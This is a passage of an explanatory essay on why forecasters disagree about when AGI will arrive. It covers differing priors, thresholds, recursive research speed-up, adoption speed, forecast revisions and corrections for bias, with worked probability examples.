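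Rosenberg and colleagues connect the disagreement to broader worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fate of large mammals after humans arrived and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. Both groups said they would change their minds if their peers did. The organisers think they would more likely be treating their peers' change of view as a sign of important new evidence than conforming.

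The organisers chose people who disagreed strongly about risk, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about experts in general. The participants' failure to converge was not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations on other subjects. About 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

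### Can rational people keep disagreeing?

A theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann seems to imply that lasting disagreement is irrational. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains that perfectly rational people must reach the same probability if they start with the same beliefs and if their current estimates and their rationality are common knowledge among them. This result depends heavily on the assumption of identical starting beliefs, which is doubtful.

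Suppose Omar thinks the world usually changes slowly, so he starts with a 10% chance of AGI by 2035, while Lena starts at 50%. Both then see evidence that is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2035 than if it won't. Omar's odds rise from 1:9 to 1:3, or 25%, and Lena's rise from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75%. The gap between them grows from 40 to 50 percentage points, although both reacted correctly to the evidence.

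A gap that remains after experts argue about it is weak evidence of bias. Payment and discussion can reduce careless answers, misunderstandings and insincere forecasts, but they may do little about a bias that people can't see in themselves, such as the hunch that drew them into a field. The tournament and the collaboration make carelessness an unlikely explanation for most of the gap, but they can't show whether Omar or Lena had the better starting point.

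### Different thresholds and different information

The forecasts in the table use different thresholds, which accounts for part of their spread. A superhuman AI researcher only has to do AI research, and can do it inside one company. LEAP's AGI has to be on the market, affordable to run and good at every desk job, and most of the panel has to agree that it exists.

Different thresholds can't explain the whole gap, because the AI Futures Project's forecast is for AI better than top experts, which requires more skill than LEAP's threshold does. Suppose it took ten more years for such an AI to be sold cheaply and for LEAP's panel to agree that it counts. The project's 35 to 65% chance before 2028 would then become 35 to 65% before 2038, while the LEAP experts' figures imply only about 20% by 2039.

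Definitions also seem to matter little in the wider argument about AI risk. *Why They Disagree* (2025) classified the root causes of disagreement in debates about existential risk:

| Root of the disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Causal models (what leads to what) | 40% |
| Forecasts | 26% |
| Facts | 19% |
| Values | 11% |
| Definitions | 4% |

Facts made up 39% of the premises people used but only 19% of the roots of their disagreements, so opponents often accept each other's facts and disagree about what follows from them. Definitions probably matter more in disagreements about arrival dates, because every date depends on a threshold for what counts as arrival.

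The experts also had different information. The LEAP experts answered about six months before the AI Futures authors did, and METR published a report on Anthropic in between. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though METR's staff would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. According to Sarma and colleagues, the companies own the most informative data on AI's role in research, so outsiders rarely see such evidence.

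Access to that evidence doesn't reliably produce early dates. Erdil, who works at an AI company, expects full automation later than Kokotajlo, who doesn't work at one. People with the same evidence can also disagree widely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its software engineers than give up AI for coding. Lifland and Kokotajlo work together and use the same basic model, but Kokotajlo's median for this "automated coder" was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo was 90% confident it would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070.

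### Whether AI research speeds itself up

Erdil traces his disagreement with Kokotajlo mainly to the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI finds more efficient ways to use a company's fixed stock of computers and data, which produces better AI, and the loop continues until the company makes perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks this is 10 to 20% likely within three years. Kokotajlo thinks AI will probably automate AI research fully in 2027, and that current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do, will then disappear fairly quickly.

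A simple model shows why the answer matters so much. Suppose that AI does all the research, and that doubling the total research effort to date doubles the efficiency of software *r* times. Each doubling of efficiency also doubles the speed of research. Then:

*time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r − 1)*

If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take:

| Value of *r* | Time for ten doublings (years) |
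|---|---|
| 0.8 | 25 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 1.25 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 3.3 |

Each doubling is faster than the last when *r* is above 1 and slower when *r* is below 1. Two researchers who read the same papers and choose values of 0.8 and 1.25 will disagree by about 19 years, even if neither is biased.

Research also needs experiments, and faster software may not provide enough computing power for them. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that more computing power for experiments could explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. He had largely confirmed METR's findings before growing less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. He mainly objects that the report covers only the automation of AI research. AI that excels at AI research might still lack data about other kinds of work. Someone who already expected that bottleneck has little reason to change their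 mind because of the report.

### How fast organisations change

People who expect AI to spread slowly through the economy can still accept early dates for capability. A hospital that buys an excellent diagnostic system still has to satisfy regulators, settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganise its staff. Physical work requires robots and factories, and workers or voters may resist. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of Danish workers that found minimal effects on the labour market up to early 2024. They also cite the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that past shifts in power between nations depended more on spreading a technology widely than on inventing it.

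People who expect rapid change think such precedents may be misleading. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Electric motors couldn't redesign factories, but sufficiently capable AI might plan its own introduction, learn each organisation's habits on the job and solve many of the problems that delay adoption. Firms that fear losing to a competitor would have a strong reason to let it do so. On this view, figures for today's AI are weak evidence of how quickly organisations would adopt AGI.

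The available statistics are consistent with both views, since small economic effects would be expected if diffusion is slow, but also in the early years of a technology that later transforms the economy. The two groups could settle part of their disagreement by giving separate dates for when AI can do a job and when it does most of that job in practice.

### Do the dates follow the evidence?

The AI Futures Project revises its forecasts often enough to show how its authors respond to news. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) appeared, and moved later during that year. Since then it has moved earlier:

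| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | About the end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives specific reasons for the April change. New models had continued the fast growth in METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI can complete, so Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. This second change is a judgement, so enthusiasm could influence it more easily than the first, which rests on measurements.

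The November change followed a METR report which implied that AI was speeding up progress far more than expected. Even the most aggressive version of the project's August model had put the chance of such a large speedup below 4%. A change of mind was reasonable after that, but all six authors relied heavily on this one report about one company. If METR was wrong, they probably share its error.

Other forecasters revised their dates in the same directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracks people who have published several forecasts under similar definitions. During 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community also moved their dates later, and only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier. All of those who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. This agreement could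 come from shared evidence or from copying, but people who simply wanted an early date would have had little reason to move theirs later in 2025.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected reactions to METR's report. Many people reconsidered their dates, and Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but many others remained sceptical. LEAP's members had also differed in their reactions to the events of the previous nine months. When they were asked again how large AI's impact would be by 2040, 74% stayed within one point of their earlier answer on a ten-point scale, 15% raised their answer by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point.

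FutureSearch proposes a stricter test, which is that good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Suppose someone gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance and thinks that next year's news has a 70% chance of raising this to 50%. The other possible outcome must then lower it to *x*, where:

*0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × x = 40%, so x ≈ 17%*

If forecasters expect bad news to lower their estimate only to 35%, their estimate should already be 45.5%. This rule applies to the probability of AGI by a fixed year, not to median arrival dates, which can move later as time passes without AGI.

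The AI Futures Project's revisions are good evidence that its forecasters respond to events, but not that their dates are right. A forecaster who is always three years too early can still move the date in the right direction after every piece of news.

### The other side is biased too

Each side can explain away the other's dates by questioning its motives or by accusing it of giving recent progress too much or too little weight. Part of Patel's interview with Kokotajlo and Erdil is headed "People are in denial about how good AI already is", while Tadepalli's subtitle is "people are updating too quickly". Both claims could be true of different people, and neither gives an arrival date.

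A reader of Patel's essay on superintelligence asked whether he had "a real job" in which he used AI every day. The reader did, and wasn't seeing what Patel described. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) separates the question about Patel's job from the question of what AI can do. Patel replied that he did use AI every day, and that he had spent a year and a half arguing that its weakness at learning limits its usefulness. The reader's experience at work is evidence about AI, while Patel's job title is only a reason to check his claims.

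The same distinction applies to company leaders. How far to discount a leader's forecast depends on how likely the leader would be to say "soon" if AGI were near and if it were far off:

*odds after = odds before × P(says "soon" if AGI is near) / P(says "soon" if AGI is far off)*

Suppose you give AGI by 2030 a 30% chance. You think a leader would say "soon" 95% of the time if AGI will arrive by then and 80% of the time if it won't. Hearing "soon" from the leader should raise your estimate to about 34%. If the leader would say it whatever the evidence, your estimate should stay at 30%. It should fall only if the leader is more likely to say "soon" when AGI is far off.

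Completely discounting the leader's statement therefore removes it from the evidence but does not support a late date. The same reasoning applies to a sceptic whose reputation depends on AI failing. Someone who completely discounts both still has to study the technology to estimate a date.

### When a correction is justified

Forecasters can correct for a bias if they know its size and have reason to think it applies to the forecast. Sometimes they don't need its size, because a constant bias leaves the growth rate unchanged, as Lifland and colleagues argued in August. For example, surveys of Anthropic's staff put the speed-up in coding from AI at 1.25 times, then at 4 times seven months later. Staff probably exaggerate, but the gain they reported above normal speed rose 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3. If they always report twice the true gain, the true gain also rose 12-fold, from 0.125 to 1.5.

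The bias still affects the arrival date, because it changes the starting point:

*months left = doubling time × log₂((speed-up needed − 1) / (speed-up now − 1))*

Kokotajlo estimated in August that the current speed-up was 2, that an automated coder would bring it to 20, and that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months. This simple method puts the automated coder about 21 months away, in May 2028. If the true speed-up was only 1.5, the gain was half his estimate, and arrival moves one doubling time, or five months, later.

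A bias that grows over time is more serious. If staff had reported accurately at first but the true speed-up had reached only 2 after seven months, the gain would have doubled every 3.5 months instead of about every two months. The surveys alone can't show which kind of bias they contain.

An experiment can measure the bias, but the result may not hold later. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2025 METR trial in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower, although they thought it had made them 20% faster. It would have been a mistake to conclude that every later report of a gain was really a loss, because in a METR study from February 2026, AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was an underestimate, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part.

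When the size of a bias is uncertain, a correction should widen the forecast as well as move it. Suppose a forecast of an arrival date has a standard deviation of ten years. The best estimate is that the forecast is three years too early, and the error in that estimate is independent, with a standard deviation of five years. The median should then move three years later, and the standard deviation should rise to √(10² + 5²), or about 11 years.
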